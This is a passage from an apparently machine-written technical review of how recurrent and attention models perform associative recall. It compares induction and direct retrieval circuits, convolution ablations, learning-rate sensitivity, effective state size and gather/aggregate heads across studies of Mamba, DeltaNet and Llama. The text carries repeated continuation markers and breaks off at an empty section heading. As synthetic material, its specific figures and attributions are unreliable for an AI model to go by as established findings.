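The result of the test between layers depends on where a layer ends. In Based, the first layer is a short convolution that brings C to the position of the 3, and the second layer stores the pair in a matrix and reads it out at the query. Mamba also has a short convolution followed by a matrix memory, but both are in one layer. The test therefore identifies induction in Based and direct retrieval in Mamba, although the two models use similar operations in the same order.

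DeltaNet's direct retrieval probably also includes an earlier binding step, because its update writes a value under a key while the model reads the text. Arora and colleagues didn't look inside DeltaNet's or Hyena's layers.

### Keys and values that are not adjacent

In the standard recall test, a value always directly follows its key, which suits a short convolution well. Arora and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the key and value can be several tokens apart. Its texts come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for rewriting symbols in which each rule has a probability. A rule may produce both finished tokens, called terminals, and symbols that other rules rewrite.

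Suppose one rule turns S into X b m, and another turns X into c d k. Together they produce the text

c d k b m

The last token of each rule is the parent of the other tokens it produces. So k is the parent of c and d, and m is the parent of b. The model receives the text and a query token, and has to return the query's parent. For c the answer is k, which comes two positions later. A model that returned the next token would wrongly answer d. The parent resembles the head of a phrase in a natural language, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is.

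The most analyzed version of the grammar had 40 nonterminal symbols, 20 terminal symbols, and rules that each produce up to five symbols. Mamba ranked first, but its lead over Attention can't have been large at width 256, where Attention answered 96.25% of the queries correctly.

Part of this success doesn't require recall. Attention with a single layer, which had failed on the standard test, scored 74.69% here. The grammar is the same in training and testing, so a model can learn that certain parents are likely for certain tokens, whatever the text contains. To measure this, the researchers kept 20% of the possible query-answer pairs out of training. At width 256, Attention scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on new ones. Mamba no longer ranked first in this experiment, and H3 beat it on new pairs at three of the five widths. Mamba was also unusually accurate on familiar pairs for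 its accuracy on new ones, which suggests that it had memorized more of the grammar.

A variant in which the model had to name a token's rightmost sibling was too easy to be useful. Nearly all architectures exceeded 80% at every width, probably because a rule often determines the sibling in advance and because a token can be its own rightmost sibling.

The interventions divided the architectures the same way as before. Attention and Based showed the association at the value, which here is the parent, while Mamba showed direct retrieval. Induction in an attention model therefore doesn't depend on adjacency. A head that always attends to the previous token would fail for c and k, so the first layer must have learned which earlier tokens belong to a parent.

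Removing Mamba's convolution changed where the association appeared under intervention. Models without the convolution had failed the standard test, but they learned Associative Treecall, and the association now appeared at the value between the two layers, as in Attention. The first layer's state-space part must have carried information about the key forward to the parent, and the second layer retrieved it. The first layer could do this by keeping the last few tokens in its state and reading them out when the parent arrives.

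That result weakens the claim that Mamba needs a convolution for recall. A state that can carry a key over several tokens to its parent should also be able to carry it over one token to its value. Mamba's failure on the standard test without a convolution would then come from the solution that training finds, at least in two-layer models.

### Where Mamba joins the key to the value

In both Koren and colleagues' hash-table circuit and Arora and colleagues' interventions, Mamba's convolution does the binding and its state-space part does the retrieval. In the hash-table circuit, the layer writes the pair to its state at the value, but in nine of the ten models on which Arora and colleagues intervened, it did so one token later.

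| | Koren and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model they analyzed | Linear Mamba without gate or decay | Full Mamba |
| Layers | One | Two |
| Convolution | Two tokens | Four tokens |
| Task | Several queries among random filler | One query after a divider |
| Evidence | Combined weight matrices | Interventions on activations |
| Binding position | Value | Next key in nine of ten models |

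The simplest explanation is the length of the convolution. Koren and colleagues' linear model has a two-token filter, which can combine C and 3 only at the value. We can't tell from their ablation whether longer filters change this, because a full Mamba with a four-token filter and a stripped-down one with a two-token filter both reached 100%. Arora and colleagues' models with two-token filters also learned the task, and if they bind through the convolution in one layer, they must do it at the value too.

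The simplification may matter in other ways. Full Mamba also has a step size, a gate and nonlinear functions, any of which could make it easier to write at a key than at a value. Neither study tests this.

The tasks are a less likely cause. In both, the value directly follows the key and another token follows the value, so a model with a four-token filter could bind at either position. But training clearly plays a part, since one of Arora and colleagues' ten models used the value position despite having the same architecture and task as the others. A different random starting point or learning rate can apparently determine which of two arrangements a model learns when both work about equally well.

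Two experiments would separate these explanations. The first would restore the convolution's output at the value in full Mamba models with a two-token filter. The second would train Koren and colleagues' linear model with a four-token filter and check from its combined weights whether a query matches the stored position's previous token or the one before that. Restoring the recurrent state after each token would also show directly when a pair enters memory.

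The intervention method has limits that a better choice of position wouldn't remove. Corrupting the key shows how information about the key travels, but shows less about the value, which is the same in both texts. Corrupting the value as well would show where the model stores the value and whether it moves with the key. Restoring one position at a time can miss information that a model spreads over several positions, but that can't have happened much here, since restoring a single position usually recovered the whole effect.

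All of these models are small, with at most three layers and a width of 256, and they were trained only on artificial texts in which every key is a single token. In ordinary text, keys such as names often consist of several tokens, and other words may separate them from their values. Arora and colleagues list not testing real-world models as a limitation. Some evidence suggests that the convolution plays a similar role outside synthetic tasks. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* studies a model that has to work out which of two people receives something, and its interventions suggest that the convolutions in layer 39 shift names one position forward.

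## Removing one component at a time: convolution, update rule and training

Without a short convolution, both the Mamba models of Arora, Rathi and colleagues and the simplified Mamba layer of Koren and colleagues failed the standard recall test. In ablation experiments like these, researchers remove a part, retrain the model and compare the accuracy. If accuracy drops, either no choice of the remaining weights solves the task, or training didn't find one that does. A single successful run without the part rules out the first explanation, but no number of failed runs can prove it.

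### Why a plain sum can't recall

Koren and colleagues shortened the convolution to one token only after removing the decay, so their layer's state was a plain sum with one term per token. The order of the terms doesn't change a sum, so A 2 C 3 and A 3 C 2 leave the same state. Whatever the learning rate, a single layer must therefore give the same answer to the query C in both cases, although the right answers are 3 and 2. At best, the layer can guess among the values it has read, as Koren and colleagues' models seem to have done.

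A layer with input-dependent decay or the delta rule can distinguish the two orders because, when it processes the 3, it changes what the C left in the state by an amount that depends on the 3. Mamba multiplies each state entry by its own factor, whereas Mamba-2 uses one factor for a whole head, so the 3 can leave a more detailed trace in Mamba. Later tokens blur this trace because they change the same entries. It takes experiments to find out whether a network can learn to read it.

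### Recall without the convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto suspected that earlier comparisons had used poor learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. In more than 3,000 runs, they trained attention and recurrent models on copying and on MQAR, with 4 to 64 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. Attention did well over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow range, which a coarse search like the one in *Zoology* can miss. With a finer search, two-layer Mamba models solved MQAR on sequences much longer than their width.

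They then changed the parts of one-layer models, with a feed-forward network after each layer:

| One-layer model | Accuracy on MQAR |
|---|---|
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on the queries | 2% |
| Attention, convolution on the keys | 99% |
| Attention, convolution on the values | 99% |
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without the convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without the gate | 98% |
| Only Mamba's recurrent part | 98% |

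Mamba's recurrent part can therefore bind and retrieve without a convolution, at least on lists of this length. The experiment doesn't show how it does this, and the layer may use a different mechanism when the convolution is present.

The attention results mostly fit the induction circuit. A convolution on the keys puts the C into the key vector at the 3, where the query can match it, while a convolution on the queries leaves that key unchanged. The success of a convolution on the values is harder to explain, because the query matches the first C, and if the filter covers only earlier tokens, the value vector at that position can't contain the 3. Okpekpe and Orvieto don't discuss this.

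They report that one-layer attention recalls one pair on average, regardless of the length of the list, and suggest that it lacks memory. But a model that picks a random value from the context would also get one pair right on average, so one-layer attention may have learned only which values occurred.

They compared training curves to look for induction. Olsson and colleagues had found that Transformers form induction heads during a short phase that appears as a bump in the training loss (the error that training reduces). One-layer attention showed such a bump without any gain in accuracy, while Hyena improved smoothly. Mamba showed a bump and also solved the task. The paper's abstract states that the dynamics of recurrent models do not resemble the formation of induction heads, but its analysis likens Mamba's bump to attention's. A loss curve shows when a model learned something, but it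 is weak evidence of the mechanism. One-layer attention had a bump even though it never learned to recall.

The shape of the model also mattered. On copying, a Mamba with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, the shape that Jelassi and colleagues had used, reached 16%. A Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,408 reached 100% with the same 150 million parameters. If both had the same state dimension, the wider model had about 31% fewer state entries in total, so a larger state can't explain its better result.

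Among the recurrent models, only DeltaNet matched the Transformer's tolerance for different learning rates. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay causes the instability in Mamba and Mamba-2. If the state shrinks at every step, an early token has less and less influence on a later error, so training gets a weak signal about how to store it. The delta rule shrinks only the part of the state that lies along the current key.

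They conclude that Transformers and recurrent models differ mainly in how well they train, not in what they can express. That is plausible for lists of up to 64 pairs. For longer lists, the limit from the counting argument still applies, whatever the learning rate.

### Toggling parts at equal state size

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, switched single parts on and off in very small models, each with one layer, a width of 32, 1,024 state entries and about 29,000 parameters. Their preprint's results are preliminary and have not been peer reviewed. The models had to recall 32 pairs whose values came from only 26 tokens. A model that picks one of the 32 pairs' values at random scores about 0.07.

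The table gives accuracy at a single learning rate, averaged over 10 training runs from different random starting points, called seeds. The average for Gated DeltaNet without the convolution is over 20 runs.

| Recurrent layer | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without delta-type erasing | 0.390 | 0.958 |

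Removing the convolution reduced performance by 0.47 in Gated DeltaNet and 0.44 in Mamba-2. Mamba-2 is a "diagonal" layer, meaning it scales the old state without erasing along a key. Each convolution adds about 500 parameters and no recurrent state.

When Boesch and Wee tried three learning rates, the score of Gated DeltaNet without the convolution rose to 0.870, while Mamba-2 without it reached only 0.172. Gated DeltaNet with the convolution scored 0.999 after tuning, so the convolution's advantage in that layer shrank to 0.13. The 0.870 came at the highest of the three rates, so a wider search might reduce the gap further.

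The Mamba-2 result seems to conflict with Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98% without a convolution. They removed it from the original Mamba, which has a separate decay factor for every state entry, and their models were wider and had a feed-forward network. With only one decay factor per head, Mamba-2 may retain too little information about token order. The middle column of the table fits this explanation, since accuracy is lowest with one factor per head, higher with one per key channel (RWKV-7 without erasing), and highest with delta-type erasing. But the layers differ in other ways, and neither study tests this explanation. Boesch and Wee's version of Mamba-2 also trains worse than the official one, which reached 0.867 with its convolution at the same state size and learning rate, and 0.955 after tuning.

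RWKV-7 gives the cleanest test of the update rule, because the versions with and without delta-type erasing have the same number of parameters. Without the convolution, erasing added 0.26, or 0.32 in a second set of ten runs. With the convolution, it added 0.03, and after tuning, both versions were close to perfect. How much the update rule contributes therefore depends on whether another part already does the binding.

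These differences appeared only when memory was scarce. With 16 times as much state, every layer solved every setting. The 32 pairs are also at the limit Lindqvist and Orvieto measured for linear attention, one pair per 32 entries, although their task had far more possible values.

In an early experiment with three seeds, adding decay to DeltaNet appeared to lower accuracy by 0.32. With 20 seeds, mean accuracy was 0.561 without decay and 0.518 with it, a difference well within the noise. The preprint's discussion section still cites the 0.32 figure.

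### Four pairs followed by distractors

In a further experiment, Boesch and Wee gave two-layer models four pairs, then distractor tokens in the same format, then the query. Attention answered every query correctly at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256. Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 all scored between 0.017 and 0.019, no better than chance (0.019).

Lack of memory can't be the reason, because the same kind of Gated DeltaNet layer had held 32 pairs. Decay is also unlikely, since it should do more damage over longer distances, but accuracy was at chance at every length. Boesch and Wee suggest that the models never learned to store the pairs and ignore the distractors. Only one token per sequence counted towards the training error, so the layer got little signal about what to keep.

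They tested this by changing the training but not the architecture. During training, the distance between the pairs and the query varied at random from zero to the maximum, while the test always used the maximum. When the query comes right after the pairs, there are no distractors between them, so the model can learn to recall first and learn to ignore distractors later. Accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000. This layer read the sequence in both directions, which a model that generates text from left to right can't do, but a version that read only forwards also succeeded in some runs.

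Not every run worked, however, so they reported how many of ten seeds exceeded an accuracy of 0.8:

| Training | Successful seeds |
|---|---|
| Fixed distance, four scored answers per sequence | 1 of 10 |
| Varying distance, one scored answer | 7 of 10 |
| Varying distance, four scored answers | 6 of 10 |
| Varying distance, four scored answers, forwards only | 5 of 10 |

The mean would be misleading here. With a fixed distance, nine runs scored 0.02 and one scored 1.00, so the mean is 0.12, but no run scored close to that. The share of successful seeds also shows how uncertain a comparison is. Seven successes against one is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but six against five doesn't show which model is better. The table is also evidence against part of the original explanation, because practice at different distances helped but scoring more answers didn't.

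At a length of 256, training at random distances failed in all nine attempts, but increasing the distance gradually worked in four of five. At 512, all six runs failed when the distance increased gradually on a fixed schedule, but all six succeeded when it increased only while accuracy stayed above 0.6. Boesch and Wee conjecture that whenever the pairs fit into the state, such failures come from training. Their evidence comes from one family of tasks on small models.

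Attention models often failed with the same training method. A version with learned position vectors failed in all five runs, and one with rotary encodings, which represent relative positions, succeeded in six of ten. Testing only the first version would have suggested that attention can't do the task.

*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports a failure in Mamba that has little to do with state size. When the question comes before the text, the model needs to store very little, but it can still fail to retrieve the answer. Changing the values that control state updates at a few tokens was enough to make retrieval succeed or fail.

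### Starting closer to attention

Training can also fail because of a model's initial weights. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman and colleagues changed only these weights in Mamba and Mamba-2. They had found that an eight-layer Mamba with a single softmax-attention layer learns to copy easily, so they initialized a recurrent layer to behave like attention.

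In this design, the decay factors start close to 1, so the state keeps nearly everything, and the step sizes start close to 1, so every channel writes with equal strength. These two settings make the layer almost identical to linear attention. The matrices that produce keys and queries start out similar, so that tokens with related vectors match. The convolution starts by passing each token through unchanged. Trockman and colleagues assume that earlier layers have already added the position information that the match needs, so this layer only has to do the retrieval.

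They tested all 16 combinations of these parts on copying, with ten seeds each. In Mamba, only the decay setting made a large difference, and the convolution setting seemed slightly harmful. Mamba-2 did best when it combined slow decay, similar keys and queries, and the unchanged convolution, often reaching 100%.

With the new starting weights, a Mamba-2 with a state dimension of 32 copied strings longer than those in training about as well as one with a dimension of 512 and the usual weights. Two-layer Mamba-2 models had trouble copying at about 1,000 tokens with the usual weights, but handled about 4,000 with the new ones. On MQAR, the limits were about 900 tokens with the usual weights and at least 1,800 with the new ones. But most runs lasted only 5,000 steps, and Jelassi and colleagues' Mamba had needed tens of thousands to learn copying. Some of the gain may therefore come from faster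 learning, and longer training would reduce that part. Even with the new weights, the models didn't handle strings much longer than those in training.

The trained layers had weight patterns similar to those of the attention layer. This is limited evidence that the architectures converge, because the researchers had started the layers near that solution. In a more informative experiment, they tested different single layers from a pretrained 48-layer Mamba, using the weights of one layer to initialize every layer of a new 12-layer model. Layer 31 especially helped copying. It had very slow decay and similar key and query weights, which had developed during training on ordinary text without any special initialization.

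The layers also didn't become plain linear attention. When Trockman and colleagues replaced the Mamba layer with a linear attention layer whose keys had 32 entries, performance was slightly worse. Increasing the keys to 1,024 entries barely helped, whereas doubling Mamba's state dimension from 32 to 64 clearly improved performance.

### How much of the state a model uses

These results suggest that many models use only part of their state. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025) measure how much in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*. A recurrent layer's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the weights form a matrix with one row per output and one column per input. For a given position i, they take the block of weights that connects earlier inputs to outputs from i onwards. The rank of this block, called the effective state size, is the smallest number of state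 entries that could carry the same information from those inputs to those outputs. It can't exceed the actual state size.

In practice, almost every weight matrix has full rank because of tiny irregularities, so Parnichkun and colleagues usually use a smoothed version. They compute the block's singular values σ, which measure how strongly each independent direction contributes, and then

$$\text{ESS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_m p_m\ln p_m\Big),\qquad p_m=\frac{\sigma_m}{\sum_n\sigma_n}$$

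Four equally strong directions give an effective size of 4. If one direction carries 97% of the total and three others carry 1% each, the effective size is about 1.2. In models such as Mamba, the weights depend on the text, so the measure gives a lower bound on the state needed for that text.

Parnichkun and colleagues trained linear attention, a version of it with fixed decay, gated linear attention (GLA) and softmax attention on MQAR. Effective state size per pair predicted accuracy much better than actual state size per pair. Effective state size also separates two kinds of failure. In state saturation, the model uses nearly all its state and needs a bigger one. In state collapse, the state is big enough but training leaves most of it unused. With 128 pairs, the two models with decay collapsed, while plain linear attention did not.

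The models with decay did worse than plain linear attention, but did better when a penalty pushed their decay factors towards 1 during training. This agrees with Lindqvist and Orvieto's finding that channel-wise gates learn to erase channels the task needs.

Effective state size also helps explain why Mamba's recurrent part is hard to train without a convolution. Parnichkun and colleagues trained two of these recurrent layers without convolutions on 128 pairs, with state dimensions from 16 to 256, and accuracy stayed near zero at every size. GLA without a convolution learned the task better as its state grew. The difference was already visible before training, when the effective state size of Mamba's layer barely grew with its actual state size.

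They found that the cause was the usual starting value of A. At the start of training, state entry n is multiplied by e^(−nΔ) at each token. If Δ is 0.01, entry 1 keeps 99% of its content, entry 16 keeps 85% and entry 256 keeps 8%, so additional entries forget too fast to be useful. Parnichkun and colleagues tested this by giving a GLA layer Mamba's decay rule. The layer also failed, and starting with a slower decay raised its accuracy.

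All these runs used one learning rate, 0.002, so the near-zero scores don't contradict Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98%. Both results fit a layer that can recall without its convolution but rarely learns to from its initialization. Mimetic initialization changes the same decay values, which explains why that part of the design mattered most in Mamba.

Keeping everything is not always best, however. Parnichkun and colleagues measured the effective state size of four one-billion-parameter language models when the text moved on to an unrelated sentence. It dropped most with softmax attention, less with GLA, hardly at all with fixed decay, and not at all with plain linear attention. The models ranked in the same order on completing repeated word pairs, the measure from *Zoology*. Forgetting never improves MQAR scores, so the settings that do best on MQAR may be wrong for ordinary text.

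### What each design can attribute to the architecture

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a part at one learning rate | That recall works without the part, if a run succeeds | That the part is necessary, if runs fail |
| Removing a part and tuning | How much of the loss better training recovers | That a wider search would fail too |
| Switching parts at equal state size | How much a part helps in one layer, given its other parts | Which class of architecture recalls better |
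| Changing the training or the starting weights | That an earlier failure came from training | Which mechanism the model learned |
| Measuring effective state size | How much of the state the layer uses | Whether it holds the right pairs |

Only the argument about plain sums shows that a layer cannot recall without its convolution, and it covers a single layer with no decay. For full Mamba, the evidence suggests that the convolution makes binding easier to learn but isn't necessary. It is less clear whether Mamba-2 needs the convolution, because every test without one failed but the search covered only three learning rates. Training Mamba and Mamba-2 without convolutions at the same state size, with slow initial decay and a wide range of learning rates, would show whether Mamba-2 fails because it has a single decay factor per head.

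## Induction and retrieval circuits in pretrained Mamba models

Small models trained on lists of random pairs have few layers and little else to learn. A language model trained on ordinary text has dozens of layers, so a pretrained Mamba could bind pairs in one layer and retrieve from them in another, as a Transformer does, or do both in a single layer, as most of the small Mamba models did.

### Matching features across architectures

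*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer with 12 layers, and Mamba-130M, which has 24. The two models use the same tokenizer, were trained on the same text collection and have token vectors of the same length, 768 entries. Even so, Wang and colleagues found almost no pairs of neurons, the single numbers inside the layers, that rise and fall together in the two models.

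They therefore translated both models' vectors into units that don't depend on the architecture. They did this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions d from a large learned dictionary:

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings x̂ close to x and penalizes the activations f, so that most of them are zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. One feature might be active only on opening brackets, and another only on return statements in code. Wang and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer's output.

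They then ran both models on the same million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the most similar activations, measured by correlation (1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion). To estimate how high this correlation could get, they repeated the search with a second Pythia, trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of autoencoders for the same Pythia.

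| Pythia's features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia, trained from a different seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

The language model is the same in the last row, so that row measures the method's noise. Retraining the Transformer lowers the correlation by 0.05, and switching to Mamba lowers it by only another 0.02. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The counterparts also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one from around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Repeating the comparison with RWKV-169M, an early RWKV model, gave similar but slightly lower figures.

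The average slightly overstates the similarity, because Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia and so twice as many candidates for the best match. The closest matches are also the least surprising. Correlations near 1 mostly belong to features that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a punctuation mark, and any language model has to represent the token it has just read. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues allow for this by subtracting each feature's correlation with the second Pythia from its correlation with Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of the features, but this figure covers all features and doesn't show how the ones involved in recall compare.

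A matched feature also shows only what a layer's output contains, not how the layer computed it. For example, a feature that is active when the previous token was C could come from a previous-token head in Pythia and a short convolution in Mamba, and the two activations would still match perfectly. The autoencoders also received only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. If a Mamba layer binds a key to its value in its own state, the bound pair may never appear in those vectors.

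### An induction circuit in layer 17

Wang and colleagues also traced how Mamba-130M completes a repeated pair. They used random tokens so the model couldn't rely on word associations learned in training. In the notation of the earlier example, the text contains C 3 F, then other tokens, then a final C, and the model should predict 3.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, a kind of interchange intervention in which the replaced activation affects the output only along chosen routes. Arora, Rathi and colleagues had repaired a corrupted run by restoring one correct activation, whereas Wang and colleagues put one activation from a corrupted text into a correct run and measured how much the model's score for 3, before the softmax, went down. A drop of 8 divides the odds of predicting 3 by about 3,000.

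Wang and colleagues first replaced the recurrent state just before the final C, one layer at a time. Replacing the state of layer 17 lowered the score by 8.1 to 10.2, and the effect was about as strong when the two Cs were 128 tokens apart as when they were eight apart. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, which shrank from 2.0 to 0.7 as the distance grew. They call the other layers mostly irrelevant, although replacing the state of layer 12 lowered the score by about 2 at the two longest distances.

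In layer 17, they replaced the input and the output of the short convolution at individual tokens. The table shows how much this lowered the score across all distances.

| Replaced in layer 17 | Corrupted token | At the C | At the 3 | At the F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the convolution | Key (C) | 8.3 to 11.4 | 1.5 at most | About 0 |
| Input to the convolution | Value (3) | 0 | 9.1 to 15.2 | About 0 |
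| Output of the convolution | Value (3) | 0 | About 0 | 9.1 to 16.8 |

The key and the value reach layer 17 at separate positions. The layer's convolution combines them at the F, where the layer writes them to its state. In a Transformer, however, a previous-token head has already carried the C to the 3 before the induction head's layer begins. If an earlier Mamba layer did the same, corrupting the key would have a large effect at the 3 in the first row, but the effect there was small. The pretrained model therefore binds and retrieves in a single layer, out of 24.

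Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and Transformers implement the same induction algorithm, which is true of induction in the broad sense. Their evidence is stronger for binding than for retrieval. They showed that the retrieved answer depends on the state just before the final C, but did not show how the layer matches this state with the query. They took the Transformer circuit from earlier research, report no interventions on Pythia, and describe their comparison of the circuits as qualitative. All the figures come from one model with 130 million parameters.

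### Writing one token late

Wang and colleagues use the term "off-by-one" for this delay, in which information about a token enters the state at the next position. They also found it in a second task, where the model should continue "Then, Brandon and Mark went to the hospital. Mark gave a computer to" with "Brandon". When they changed the names, the effect passed through the convolution's output at the token right after each name.

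The architecture doesn't require this delay, because a filter of four tokens also covers both C and 3 at the 3 and at the token after the F. Replacing the output at either of those positions made almost no difference. Of the two-layer models studied by Arora, Rathi and colleagues, nine out of ten also bound the pair at the next key, so the delay isn't limited to lists of random pairs or to very small models. However, both experiments used filters of four tokens, and neither tested a pretrained model with a filter of two.

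Wang and colleagues don't know why the pattern forms. It does little harm, because Mamba updates its state before reading from it, so a pair written at the F is already available there.

### Gathering and aggregating

A convolution over four tokens can't bind everything that a language model needs to recall. An answer option in a multiple-choice test, for instance, can easily be ten tokens long. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied this kind of recall with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. One of their examples asks for the central node of a wireless network and lists four options, including "B. Access Point". To answer B, the model has to know the fact and also find the matching letter in the prompt.

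Bick and colleagues found that recall happens in two stages. In a multiple-choice prompt, a gather head collects the tokens of each option, including its letter, into one vector at the line break after that option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt puts most weight on the line break after the correct option and retrieves that option's letter. Lieberum and colleagues had described both kinds of head in a Transformer in 2023. Bick and colleagues argue that the heads serve recall in general and that state-space models also develop them.

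They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a Transformer, and two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B (based on the original Mamba) and Llamba-8B (based on Mamba-2). Where the original Mamba has no heads, they treated each channel as one. They located the important heads in three steps:

1. They removed layers from the end of the model, one after another. Scores on tests of factual and everyday knowledge, which don't ask for a letter, declined steadily. MMLU scores hardly changed until the removal of one particular layer made them collapse. They kept the smallest model that still worked.
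2. From this small model, they removed one layer at a time and put it back. Removing either of the last two layers destroyed the MMLU score, with little effect on the knowledge tests.
3. In those two layers, they switched off individual heads, and then everything except the few heads that mattered.

The table shows MMLU accuracy, in percent, with only the critical heads left in the last two layers.

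| Model | Critical heads (gather + aggregate) | Both stages | No gather heads | No aggregate heads | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 + 1 | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| Llamba-8B | 1 + 2 | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 4 + 4 | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |

In Llama, each stage is useless without the other. Both state-space models still score 36% to 42% with one stage missing, well above chance, although Bick and colleagues describe the accuracy as falling to nearly random levels. Either some of the gathering or aggregating must happen elsewhere in these models, or each layer must be able to do part of what the other does.

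Ablation shows only that the heads are needed. To test whether they work as proposed, Bick and colleagues restricted what the remaining heads could read. For the state-space models, they applied the restriction to the attention-like weights that can be computed from a recurrence. Gather heads could use only the tokens of one option and its line break, and aggregate heads could use only the line breaks. Bick and colleagues report that all three models scored as well as the unmodified versions, although Falcon-Mamba's four aggregate heads had earlier recovered only 86% of its full score. This result is the study's best evidence that the two architectures share a mechanism, because it rules out the possibility that the heads depend on other connections.

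Of the two state-space models, only Falcon-Mamba is independent evidence of convergence with Llama-3.1-8B. Llamba was trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, and its critical heads are in the same two layers as its teacher's, 16 and 17, so it may have copied the arrangement. Falcon-Mamba was trained without this teacher, and its critical layers are 35 and 36 of 64, also near the middle.

### Recalling from a dictionary

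The MMLU results might not hold on other tasks, so Bick and colleagues also gave the models a list of word-number pairs, such as "scallops:84", and asked for the number paired with one of the words. With 20 pairs, the full Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.6% correctly. Removing its critical gather head lowered the score to 76%, and removing its critical aggregate head lowered it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more as the list grew. A single head therefore mattered much less here than in the pruned model on MMLU.

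Bick and colleagues then switched off each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much accuracy fell on this task. The top 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B include neither of the two critical to its MMLU score. None of the 50 is in layer 17, and the top seven are in layers 8 to 15. Llamba's three critical MMLU heads are also missing from its top 50. The ranking used a particular prompt and scoring method, and they found that with a space added at the end of the prompt, the lists in the task had to be much longer before switching off one head had a similar effect. Still, the two tests don't identify the same heads, which weakens the claim that one small set of heads does the recall in both.

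The next experiment used this ranking to disable heads in groups. The table shows the results with the top 20 disabled. Scores are percentage accuracies, except for LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage and is scored by perplexity, where lower is better.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, all heads | Without 20 | Llamba-8B, all heads | Without 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1% | 38.1% | 60.7% | 59.0% |
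| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 45.1% | 29.2% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 90.8% | 79.5% | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| LAMBADA (perplexity) | 3.4 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Knowledge tests | 68.5% | 64.8% | 69.1% | 68.6% |

Llama has 1,024 heads, so 2% of them account for about 70% of its accuracy above chance on MMLU. Ablating these heads also reduced its score on grade-school mathematics problems from 27.3% to 9.4%. The size of the loss depends on the question format. On science questions, the ablation reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 49.3% when Llama answered in a chat, but only from 54.9% to 47.3% in the ordinary version of the test, which compares the likelihood of whole answers.

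Bick and colleagues interpret Llamba's small losses as a sign of redundancy, with many weak heads each contributing a little. Another possibility is that their ranking failed to find the heads that matter, since most of the heads in it changed Llamba's accuracy on the dictionary task by less than three percentage points. Llamba's scores on BBH and SWDE were also low to begin with, which left little room for them to fall. On LAMBADA, where Llamba started close to Llama, it lost nearly as much as Llama did. The smaller Llamba-3B lost ten points on MMLU with only ten heads disabled.

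### Why state-space models aggregate less sharply

The number of aggregate heads that the pruned models need gives firmer support to the redundancy claim. Llama reaches 98% of its MMLU score with one head, while Llamba needs two to reach 95% and Falcon-Mamba needs four to reach 86%. The heads' weights also differ, with Llama's concentrated on a few tokens. In the state-space models, gather heads pick up tokens from outside the option, and aggregate heads put weight on both a line break and its neighbours. Bick and colleagues attribute this blurring to the hidden state, which changes gradually from token to token.

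Like linear attention, these layers have no softmax to suppress tokens that match the query only partly. A recurrent layer could still separate a line break from its neighbour by giving the two tokens unrelated keys, or by hardly writing the neighbour to its state. But the short convolution may make this harder, because its filter spans four tokens, so neighbouring positions share three of their four inputs. Aggregation is affected more than gathering because the line breaks it has to tell apart are spread over the whole prompt. Hybrid models avoid the problem by leaving aggregation to their attention layers, as ablations of Zamba2 show.

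Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, suspect that Mamba also handles its state poorly. In Mamba-130M, they single out layer 20, which had the second-largest effect on induction at short distances. They trace much of the problem to the constant term in the formula for the step size Δ, which controls writing and forgetting. Without retraining, multiplying 590 of the layer's 768 activation dimensions by 5 or 2 raised accuracy in finding a single fact in a long text from 84% to 92%. The intervention doesn't test binding or retrieval separately, and the results are inconsistent. On an instruction-following test, Mohan and colleagues report their largest gain in one experiment, but in another the modified model scores 72.5%, the same as the original.

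### Serial recall in seven models

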